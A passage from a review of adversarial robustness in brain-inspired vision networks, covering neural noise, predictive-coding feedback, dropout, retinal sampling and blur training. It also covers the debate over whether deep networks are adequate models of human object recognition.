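Most of VOneNet's protection came from the noise in its simulated V1. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* investigated how noise protects a network by perturbing single photographs in many ways, each by up to 8/255, and measuring how widely the responses to each photograph spread out in each layer. The spread stayed about the same from layer to layer in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but grew in VOneNet, as it did in a standard network. So noise does not protect a network by keeping its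 response to a perturbed image close to its response to the original.

The noise in VOneNet makes its responses to a photograph hard to tell apart from its responses to perturbed copies. Repeated presentations of the photograph produce a cloud of different responses, and perturbed copies produce a second cloud. Where the clouds overlap, a response could have come from either the original or a perturbed copy, so later layers cannot treat the two differently. A linear classifier trained to separate the clouds made more mistakes when the perturbations were smaller. As perturbations grew, the clouds separated and VOneNet's accuracy fell.

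A simple calculation shows why this protection runs out. Suppose that a perturbation shifts the responses of n units by Δ each, and that every unit has independent noise with standard deviation σ. An ideal observer who sees one response from each unit can tell whether the image was perturbed with probability

Φ( √n · Δ / 2σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the shift is a tenth of the noise, the observer does this well:

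| Units that shift | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Noise almost completely hides a shift in one unit, but it does not hide the same shift in thousands of units. If the perturbation is ten times weaker, the figure for 10,000 units drops back to 69%. This fits VOneNet's accuracy, which was good for perturbations smaller than one brightness step and close to zero at 4/255.

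The same arithmetic applies to the difference between a cat and a dog, so more noise also makes categories harder to separate. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise, accuracy on normal images fell as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level.

The noise does not have to resemble neural noise. When the researchers replaced VOneNet's noise, whose variance equals each unit's activity, with Gaussian noise of constant strength, the network was only marginally less robust. The effect also extends beyond vision. The researchers trained a network to recognise 793 spoken words and added noise after a simulation of the inner ear. At the best noise level, this network was only slightly less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained version.

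The attacks on the image networks were fairly thorough, using 64 steps of projected gradient descent and averaging eight gradients at each step. Using more gradients or several random starting points made no significant difference, and accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the permitted perturbation grew. Gradient masking therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

Adding randomness to a network does not always make it more robust, even to visible noise. Engineers commonly use dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* reports that dropout did not substantially improve the ability of ordinary convolutional networks to read handwritten digits covered in random pixel noise.

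### Feedback that reconstructs what the network saw

Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback within the visual cortex might protect people who have time to look at a perturbed image. In predictive coding, an influential theory of what feedback does, each brain area predicts the activity of the area below it and uses the errors to correct its own activity.

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built a network that checks its answer against the image. On the first pass, it produces provisional scores for all the categories. A feedback pathway then works backwards from these scores and generates the early-layer activity g that would fit them. The network moves its actual early-layer activity h part of the way towards this reconstruction,

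h ← h + η (g − h),

and runs forwards again. The danger is that a wrong first answer could pull the activity further in the wrong direction. The feedback therefore starts from the scores for every category, which preserves some uncertainty, and not from the winning label alone.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the feedback made a network more robust to 40-step projected gradient descent without any adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues combined feedback with adversarial training and tested the result at the usual L∞ size of 8/255. The feedback network gives an answer after each pass, so they scored both its last answer and the average of its answers:

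| Test | No feedback | Feedback, last answer | Feedback, average answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal images | 79.1% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| Gradient attack on the first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| Gradient attack on all passes | 42.3% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| Gradient-free attack on all passes | 66.6% | 51.5% | 58.8% |

In the worst case, feedback raised accuracy from 42.3% to 48.9%. This is a useful gain for a small network, and accuracy on normal images did not clearly drop.

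However, the figures suggest that the gradient attack on the feedback network was not as strong as it could have been. An attack on all the passes uses more knowledge of the network than an attack on the first pass, so it should do at least as much damage, but it did less. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the repeated computation and to steps in it that have no exact gradient. The gradient attack also lost most of its advantage over the gradient-free attack when the network had feedback, falling from 24 percentage points to between two and four. A better attack might therefore remove part of the gain in robustness.

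It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the feedback itself. The feedback network's adversarial training had the additional goal of reconstructing the normal image's features from the attacked image. This goal could improve the early layers even if the network never used its feedback afterwards.

### Predictive coding in networks that already exist

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added predictive coding to two already trained networks, VGG-16 and EfficientNetB0. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only the new feedback connections, without labels, to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. At the first step, the extended network's output is identical to the original's, so any later change must come from the feedback.

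At each following step, a layer's activity e becomes

0.8 × (input from below) + 0.1 × (prediction from above) + 0.1 × e − 0.01 × (gradient of the prediction error).

These default settings make the influence of feedback small. Without the last term, and with the other inputs held fixed, a unit's activity settles at 8/9 of the input from below plus 1/9 of the prediction from the layer above. If the input is 10 and the prediction is 4, the activity settles at about 9.3. Small corrections can add up over several layers, but the network still depends mainly on the image.

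On ImageNet photographs with random noise, both networks became more accurate from step to step, and their reconstructions moved closer to the clean photograph, even though the feedback connections had learned only from clean photographs. With the default settings, the benefit was limited to several kinds of added noise. The average over 19 types of corruption improved only after the researchers tuned the settings.

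To test computed perturbations, Choksi and colleagues selected 1,000 images that the network classified correctly at every feedback step and tried to push each one towards a particular wrong category. They used several multi-step gradient attacks and, on 100 images, an attack that uses only the network's answers. On average, the attacks succeeded less often over the feedback steps, although the trend reversed at a few perturbation sizes. The results are changes relative to the original network, so they do not give a robust accuracy to compare with other defences. Choksi and colleagues say that their networks remain far from the best ones. They also had trouble extending the method to ResNets and found no single group of settings for them that worked for all types of noise.

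Later work by members of the same group helps explain the benefit for noisy images. In *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise*, Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues found that networks relied more on predictions from higher layers as the noise increased, and that in deeper networks this increase was clearest in the lower layers. Knowledge of what objects usually look like is more useful when the image is unreliable. A computed perturbation is harder to correct this way, because it can also cause errors in the higher layers that make the predictions.

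Robustness to noise is easy to mistake for resistance to adversarial attack in this literature. *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain* reports that predictive feedback helped a network find where to grasp objects in "adversarial" images, but those images contained random Gaussian noise, not perturbations computed to fool the network. Calhas and Oliveira (2026), in *Deep Feedback Models*, also evaluate their feedback networks on noise, as well as on learning from limited data, so neither result is evidence of resistance to attack.

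### Feedback combined with randomly silenced units

In many earlier comparisons of networks with and without feedback, the networks also differed in size or in other connections. Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*. They built small networks with three convolutional layers that process an image for ten steps and give an answer at each step. All the networks had connections within each layer, and half also had feedback from the top layer to the first. Both designs had about 1.6 million weights.

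The researchers trained each design with and without dropout, which silenced half of the units at random as a rough imitation of the variability of neurons. They trained ten copies of each of the four versions on CIFAR-10, because networks of the same design can turn out differently. All four versions classified about 70% of normal images correctly.

The first test added strong random noise to between 5% and 95% of the pixels. The networks with feedback did worse than those without it when neither used dropout, but better when both did. Networks with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate of the four versions as the noise increased. The noise changed at each of the ten steps, so a network could reduce it by averaging over time. This made the test easier than a single noisy photograph would be, but it does not explain the advantage of the feedback networks, because all four versions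 could average over time to some extent.

The second test used computed perturbations with L∞ sizes from 0.01 to 0.05, or about 2.6 to 12.8 brightness steps. Networks with both feedback and dropout again did best as the perturbations grew. At the larger sizes, feedback also improved accuracy somewhat in networks trained without dropout, so the claim in the abstract that feedback helped only when combined with dropout is too strong for computed perturbations.

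This was a weak transfer attack. The researchers computed each perturbation in one step on a separate two-layer network, without using the tested networks' feedback or weights. Even at a perturbation size of 0.05, the four versions' plotted accuracies were roughly 34% to 40%, whereas a white-box attack at 8/255 can reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0%. The experiment shows that feedback and dropout together make a network less likely to share another network's errors, but it does not establish that they protect against an attacker who knows the network.

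Greco and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions the activity in the first layer occupied before and after the feedback joined the signals from the image. The number fell for all three kinds of image (normal, noisy and perturbed) only when the network had both feedback and dropout. They propose that dropout stops units from depending on one another, while feedback limits the whole population's activity to a smaller set of patterns.

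The study appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2026. In idw's *Brain research* (2026), Greco says that his group had assumed feedback alone would be enough. Maier (2026), in *Feedback Needs Noise*, summarises further controls from the published version. Replacing dropout with Gaussian noise added to the units' activity made the networks less robust, and feedback gave no advantage. Keeping dropout on during testing lowered the accuracy of every version. Maier concludes that the effect is specific to dropout.

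That considerably weakens the comparison with the brain. Neurons vary while an animal is looking as well as while it is learning, and their variability resembles added noise at least as much as it resembles switching off half of the cells. The result also differs from VOneNet's, where Gaussian noise worked well and gave the most protection when it stayed on during the attack.

### Uneven sampling and several glances

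The eye takes in a scene in a series of glances, each sharp at the centre and coarse around it. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) imitated this by sampling images unevenly, as the retina does, and by giving a network receptive fields of several sizes at each distance from the centre. Both changes improved robustness to small perturbations, and the researchers checked that gradient masking was not responsible.

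Coarse sampling averages out fine patterns, so an attacker has to use broader ones. Combining several glances may also help, just as averaging could make a population of IT sites more stable than a single site. But an attacker who knows where the network will look can target all the glances at once, so this protection means that an attack needs a larger perturbation, but the network is still vulnerable.

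A more ambitious design combined several views of an image with noise. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported high robust accuracy without adversarial training. Their method first turns one image into a stack of copies at different resolutions. For each copy, it

1. shrinks the image to a lower resolution,
2. adds random noise,
3. enlarges the result to the original size,
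4. adds random noise again.

The program also shifts the copies slightly and varies their contrast and colour. The network then makes separate predictions from several intermediate layers and the last one, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. The rule is meant to be harder to manipulate than an average, in which one layer's badly wrong prediction can outweigh the rest.

Almost every part of this design makes gradients hard to use. The noise and random shifts give a different gradient on each run, and the combining rule can hide the influence of layers that an attacker needs to change. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) attacked the design with methods adapted to these features and found much lower robustness than originally reported. The original result relied on AutoAttack, which is unreliable for noisy networks.

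The failure does not rule out a benefit from using several resolutions, because the evaluation tested the whole system and not each component. But the high scores are not evidence of such a benefit. The 2020 experiment on retinal sampling is better evidence, and it found an improvement only for small perturbations.

### Blurred and developing vision

The photographs in ImageNet are mostly sharp, but much of what people see is blurred, because it lies away from the centre of gaze or because the eye is focused at another distance. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur in convolutional neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2024) proposed that training on sharp photographs makes networks rely too much on fine detail. They trained networks on a mixture of clear and blurred images. These networks predicted neural responses to objects better than standard networks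 did, and were more sensitive to shape and more robust to several kinds of visual noise.

The improved fit to neurons is good evidence that blur belongs in the training of a brain model. The improvement with visual noise is weaker evidence about attacks, because a network can handle noise well and still have little or no resistance to attacks. Dapello and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with noisy photographs and altered textures. It handled common corruptions well, but was hardly more accurate under attack than a standard network.

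In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu and colleagues (2025) used measurements of how human sight matures from infancy to adulthood to design a curriculum in which a network's training images gradually change in the same way. The resulting networks relied much more on shape than standard ones and were more accurate on corrupted images. Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to adversarial attacks.

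When Shao and colleagues pushed networks directly towards low spatial frequencies, robustness to computed perturbations improved slightly or not at all. So if a developmental curriculum protects a network against strong white-box attacks, the order in which it learns or its greater use of shape probably matters more than the effect of early blur alone, which removes fine detail before the network can come to depend on it.

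## Does the weakness disqualify networks as models of human vision?

Small perturbations make standard networks misname photographs that people still name correctly, and no repair has fully closed the gap. The case against the networks can be put as a short argument:

1. A good model of how people recognise objects gives about the same answers as people do, and makes its mistakes on the same images.
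2. Networks change their answers when an image changes in ways that leave people's answers the same.
3. So networks are not good models of how people recognise objects, however well they predict neurons.

The argument works against standard networks as complete models of how people name objects. It is weaker against robust networks and networks used only to model neurons, and it does not apply to future networks.

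### Do people really give different answers?

The second premise is well supported for standard networks. Image changes that people almost always miss can make these networks fail almost completely. Slightly larger changes bias people's forced choices a little, but that is far from mistaking one object for another.

People and networks also disagree about most of the patterns known as fooling images. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that when people chose among 48 labels, the network's label was on average only their ninth or tenth most frequent choice. For 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the network no more often than chance. Much of the overall agreement came from a few images that look like the category the network chose, such as a pattern that resembles a chain-link fence.

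The premise that these perturbations affect networks but not people is weaker for robust networks, because perturbations computed on them also change people's answers. Robust networks and people differ more clearly on generated images that are not close to any photograph, but this disagreement doesn't involve changes too small to notice.

### Does a good model have to make the same mistakes?

No model matches its subject in every respect, and a model of V1 can be right even if it cannot recognise objects. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, distinguish statistical tools from computational models and argue that a model's quality depends on its purpose. Someone who wants an image that excites a particular V4 neuron needs a good tool and may not care whether the network works like a brain. Wichmann and Geirhos conclude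 that networks are highly valuable tools and promising, but not yet adequate, models of how people recognise objects.

Mistakes on perturbed photographs are harder to excuse than many other failures, because naming the object in a photograph is what these networks are supposed to model. Defenders often limit the claim to "core object recognition", meaning what people can recognise in a brief glance. This doesn't excuse the mistakes, because even when people saw perturbed photographs for less than a tenth of a second, they made only slightly more mistakes, while the same perturbations fooled networks most of the time.

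The premises are also only about naming objects, so they don't justify dismissing a network "however well it predicts neurons". A network might have inner layers that closely resemble IT but a final layer that reads them out differently from how a person's brain reads out IT. Such a network would be a poor model of behaviour but still a good model of IT. An encoding model isn't necessarily wrong when a faint perturbation changes its predictions, because faint perturbations can strongly affect single IT sites too.

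### The case against relying on prediction

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that a network's success at predicting neural responses is weak evidence that it works like human vision. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work differently. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score use images that differ in many ways and average the results into one number, so they do not test which features produced the match. A controlled experiment can test this by changing one property of the image, such as its texture, and keeping the others fixed.

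Their best evidence comes from networks that learned to classify photographs by a small patch of pixels instead of the object. Researchers added a patch to each training photograph, in a position that indicated the category. They then used representational similarity analysis to compare one such network with recordings from macaque IT. They had placed the patches so that categories with similar IT responses had patches close together. The network matched the recordings about as well as networks that had been trained on ImageNet and then on the same photographs without patches, even though it relied on a cue that monkeys do not use to recognise objects.

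This experiment shows that a high score is possible without shared features, but not that ordinary networks get their scores this way, because the researchers used the IT data to decide where to put the patches. However, shape and texture are already correlated in natural photographs, and the standard network that gave poor control over face-selective neurons seems to have relied too heavily on texture. So the problem Bowers and colleagues describe does seem to occur in practice.

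Their long list of differences between networks and people begins with adversarial images. It also includes, for example, a network that was shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin and classified it as an elephant with 63.9% confidence, without "cat" among its top three answers. People rely mostly on the outline and see a cat.

Another experiment used simple objects made of connected lines. People learned the objects and then saw two kinds of altered version. In one, a single line moved from above its neighbour to below it, or the reverse. In the other, two lines moved, which changed more pixels but kept all the above-and-below relations. People often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely mistook the first. Networks classified both kinds as the original, even after training on such relations. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) interprets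 this as a sign that networks track the parts and not the relations between them, because the parts were enough for good predictions during training.

The network ignores a change that matters to people, which is the reverse of an adversarial perturbation. Together, the two failures make it less plausible that sensitivity to perturbations is an isolated flaw in otherwise human-like vision.

Bowers and colleagues also cite a stricter way to compare mistakes, called error consistency. Two observers who are both usually right will agree on most images whether or not they find the same images difficult. Error consistency corrects for this with Cohen's kappa:

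κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose that a person and a network each classify 90% of images correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they agree on 85%, then κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17, which means that their mistakes have little in common despite the high agreement. Bowers and colleagues report the same κ for the ten models then at the top of Brain-Score, tested on images reduced to their edges.

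### Can better networks fix the problem?

In a reply published with the article, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) accept that sensitivity to perturbations is a real difference from people, but think it reflects the current state of a field that is changing quickly. Earlier networks failed on distorted images, and most classified by texture. Some networks now match or beat people on many distortions, and some rely on shape about as much as people do.

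If this reply is right, the gap on perturbed images should also shrink. It has shrunk in one respect, since the best robust networks now withstand attacks much better than those of 2017 did. But *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), another reply, argues that the mismatch between the strategies of networks and people is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. Also, among robust networks tested on generated images, the more robust ones were not reliably closer to people.

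The reply that networks are not yet good enough models would be wrong if new generations kept gaining accuracy and robustness while their judgments of individual images came no closer to people's. The reply is currently hard to test because its defenders can explain any failure by saying "not yet". To make it testable, they would have to say in advance how much of the gap between networks' and people's judgments should close, and by when.

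Bowers and colleagues object that people do not need adversarial training. This is a reason to doubt robust networks as models of how vision develops, but not as models of adult vision.

### Are the failures only those of particular networks?

Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, argue that each failure counts only against the network that failed. They see networks as a language for stating hypotheses about the brain. Networks can in principle approximate any dynamical system, so no experiment could refute them all. Golan and colleagues add that the discovery of adversarial perturbations led to much research on making networks robust, and they see this as how a healthy research programme should respond to a failure. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) similarly defend networks as a general framework that researchers can extend.

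Bowers and colleagues respond that they never proposed abandoning networks. Their article recommends several approaches, one of which is to keep modifying existing networks until they explain the results of controlled experiments.

If the reply by Golan, Taylor and colleagues is taken literally, no result could show it to be wrong, just as a false sentence cannot refute the English language. By the same reasoning, one network's success in predicting IT is not evidence for networks in general. A narrower claim would be testable, for example that a network trained on roughly what a person sees, without any attacks, will become about as stable as a person. Existing results are not encouraging, because standard convolutional networks, transformers and models trained on captioned images are all sensitive to small perturbations, so the weakness is not limited to one design.

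### Is there a better model?

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, complain that the critics offer no better alternative. They think a model of vision should be "image-computable", meaning it can make a prediction from any image. A separate model for each laboratory effect would cover only a tiny fraction of possible images.

Bowers and colleagues reply that several older models explain more about human vision, although they cannot recognise photographs. One of them, JIM, represents an object by its parts and the relations between them, and accounts for people's sensitivity to those relations. But JIM takes only simple line drawings as input, so it cannot be tested on the small changes to photographs that fool networks.

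Part of this dispute is about words, because a network can be the best available model of how people name photographs and still be a poor one. The claim that networks are the best available would be wrong if another kind of model more accurately predicted people's answers to ordinary and perturbed photographs.

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues have also begun turning the critics' experiments into Brain-Score tests. The first concerns the overall arrangement of an object's shape, and they report that some networks fell within the range of human variation. The original study tested four networks, none of which behaved like people. Bowers and colleagues welcome the new tests but warn against averaging the results over all conditions, because the effect of rearranging the shape is measured by comparing conditions.

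### Could brains have perturbations of their own?

In 2015 the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested that adversarial images might be a network's equivalent of visual illusions. Brains might have similar weaknesses that nobody has found, because nobody can compute a brain's gradients. Bowers and colleagues answer that human illusions are nothing like adversarial images. Many illusions are by-products of processes that help people work out the real size, colour or shape of an object.

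Recordings from monkeys make it plausible that single neurons in the primate visual system share this weakness, since the measured sensitivity of IT sites is only a lower bound. It is less plausible that perception as a whole does. If it did, attacks computed on models of the brain should mislead people with smaller and smaller image changes as the models improve. The idea would lose support if the required change stopped shrinking while it was still far larger than the change that fools standard networks. It could never be ruled out completely, because a better attack might always exist.

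Finding perturbations that fool people would not answer this argument against the networks. Its first premise requires a model and a person to respond alike to the same image. If a faint pattern made people see a cat in an image that a network still classified as a dog, the two would disagree about one more image. The discovery would undermine the separate inference that any system with such weaknesses must work on different principles from the brain.

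### How similar are two brains?

People do not agree perfectly with one another, so a model should not be expected to agree perfectly with any of them. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should resemble an animal's brain as closely as another animal's brain does, when both are compared with it in the same way.

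It is hard to choose how to compare a model with an animal. Pairing each neuron with one neuron in another animal is too strict, because no two brains have exactly matching neurons. But a very flexible mapping can make different brain areas look alike. Thobani and colleagues look for the smallest set of mappings that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They then use the same set to compare a model with an animal, predicting each one's responses from the other's.

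They first tried this on simulated animals, which were copies of AlexNet trained from different random starting weights. Surprisingly, linear regression predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well. The cause was the non-linear step that follows each weighted sum, in this case a smoothed form of rectification called softplus:

f(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

Before this step, the activity of any two copies was related almost linearly, and afterwards it was not. The researchers therefore undid the step, applied a fitted weighted sum and then redid the step. In simplified form, the prediction of copy B's activity from copy A's is

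r_B = f( W f⁻¹(r_A) ),

where W is a table of fitted weights. This predicted the copies about as well as a much more flexible seven-layer network did, and it kept different layers more clearly apart. Thobani and colleagues report that mappings chosen on the same principle also gave accurate predictions and separated brain areas in recordings from mice and scans of people.

This standard is fairer than requiring a perfect score, but whether a network meets it depends on the images. The simulated animals viewed ordinary ImageNet photographs, and fragile and robust networks often predict neurons' responses to such images equally well. To apply the standard to perturbations, researchers would need to show the same perturbed images to several animals and check whether a network predicts each animal's responses as well as another animal does.

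### Does the best-fitting model have to be the right one?

Even with a very large amount of data, the model with the highest score may be the wrong one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this by simulating experiments in which they knew the right answer. They used 20 networks and 4.5 million human judgments from a task in which people see three photographs and pick the odd one out. The procedure was as follows:

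1. Fit each network to the human judgments, using a table of weights to recombine the features in its final layer.
2. Choose one fitted network as the "true" model and use it to generate artificial judgments, with as much random variation as people show.
3. Fit all 20 networks from scratch to the artificial judgments, and see which one best predicts judgments about new images.

The network that generated the data should be chosen. Picking at random would find it 5% of the time. The success rate rose with more data but levelled off below 80%, even with millions of artificial judgments. The errors were also systematic, with some networks chosen too often and others too rarely. These errors were related to how much the fitting had changed a network's pattern of similarities between images, and to how many dimensions its features occupied afterwards.

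A success rate near 80% is far better than chance, so fitted scores do carry information. But real comparisons are harder, because the true model was always among the 20 candidates in this test, whereas no existing network exactly copies the human visual system. The figure applies to odd-one-out judgments and may differ for neurons, although neural predictivity also relies on fitted weights. Storrs and colleagues had already found that nine quite different networks explained human IT about equally well after fitting.

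Tal Golan, who led the reply that defended networks as a language for hypotheses, also has doubts about predictive scores. Avitan and Golan found a sharp trade-off between predicting judgments accurately and identifying the right model. Thobani and colleagues argue that researchers can avoid the trade-off by allowing only as much flexibility as they need to match one brain to another. The two results are compatible because Avitan and Golan did not limit their fitting in this way.

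### Choosing images on which models disagree

The other remedy is to use more informative images. In the Zuckerman Institute's interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte discusses a review he published with colleagues in August 2026. He makes the general case for controversial stimuli and says the same approach could be used for other senses and brain functions.

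Testing people on images that make two models disagree partly meets the call by Bowers and colleagues for "severe" tests, meaning experiments that would very probably expose a model if it were wrong. They recommend controlled experiments, which vary one property at a time, such as outline or texture. A program that makes two models disagree may instead change thousands of pixels at once, so people's answers show which model is wrong but not why. Experimenters would then need a controlled experiment to find the cause. Starting with a controlled experiment can find it directly, but only if someone has already thought of the right property to vary.

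The method also ranks only the models that researchers include, so the top-ranked model may still be a poor one. It is therefore important to measure how well one person's responses predict another's on the same images.
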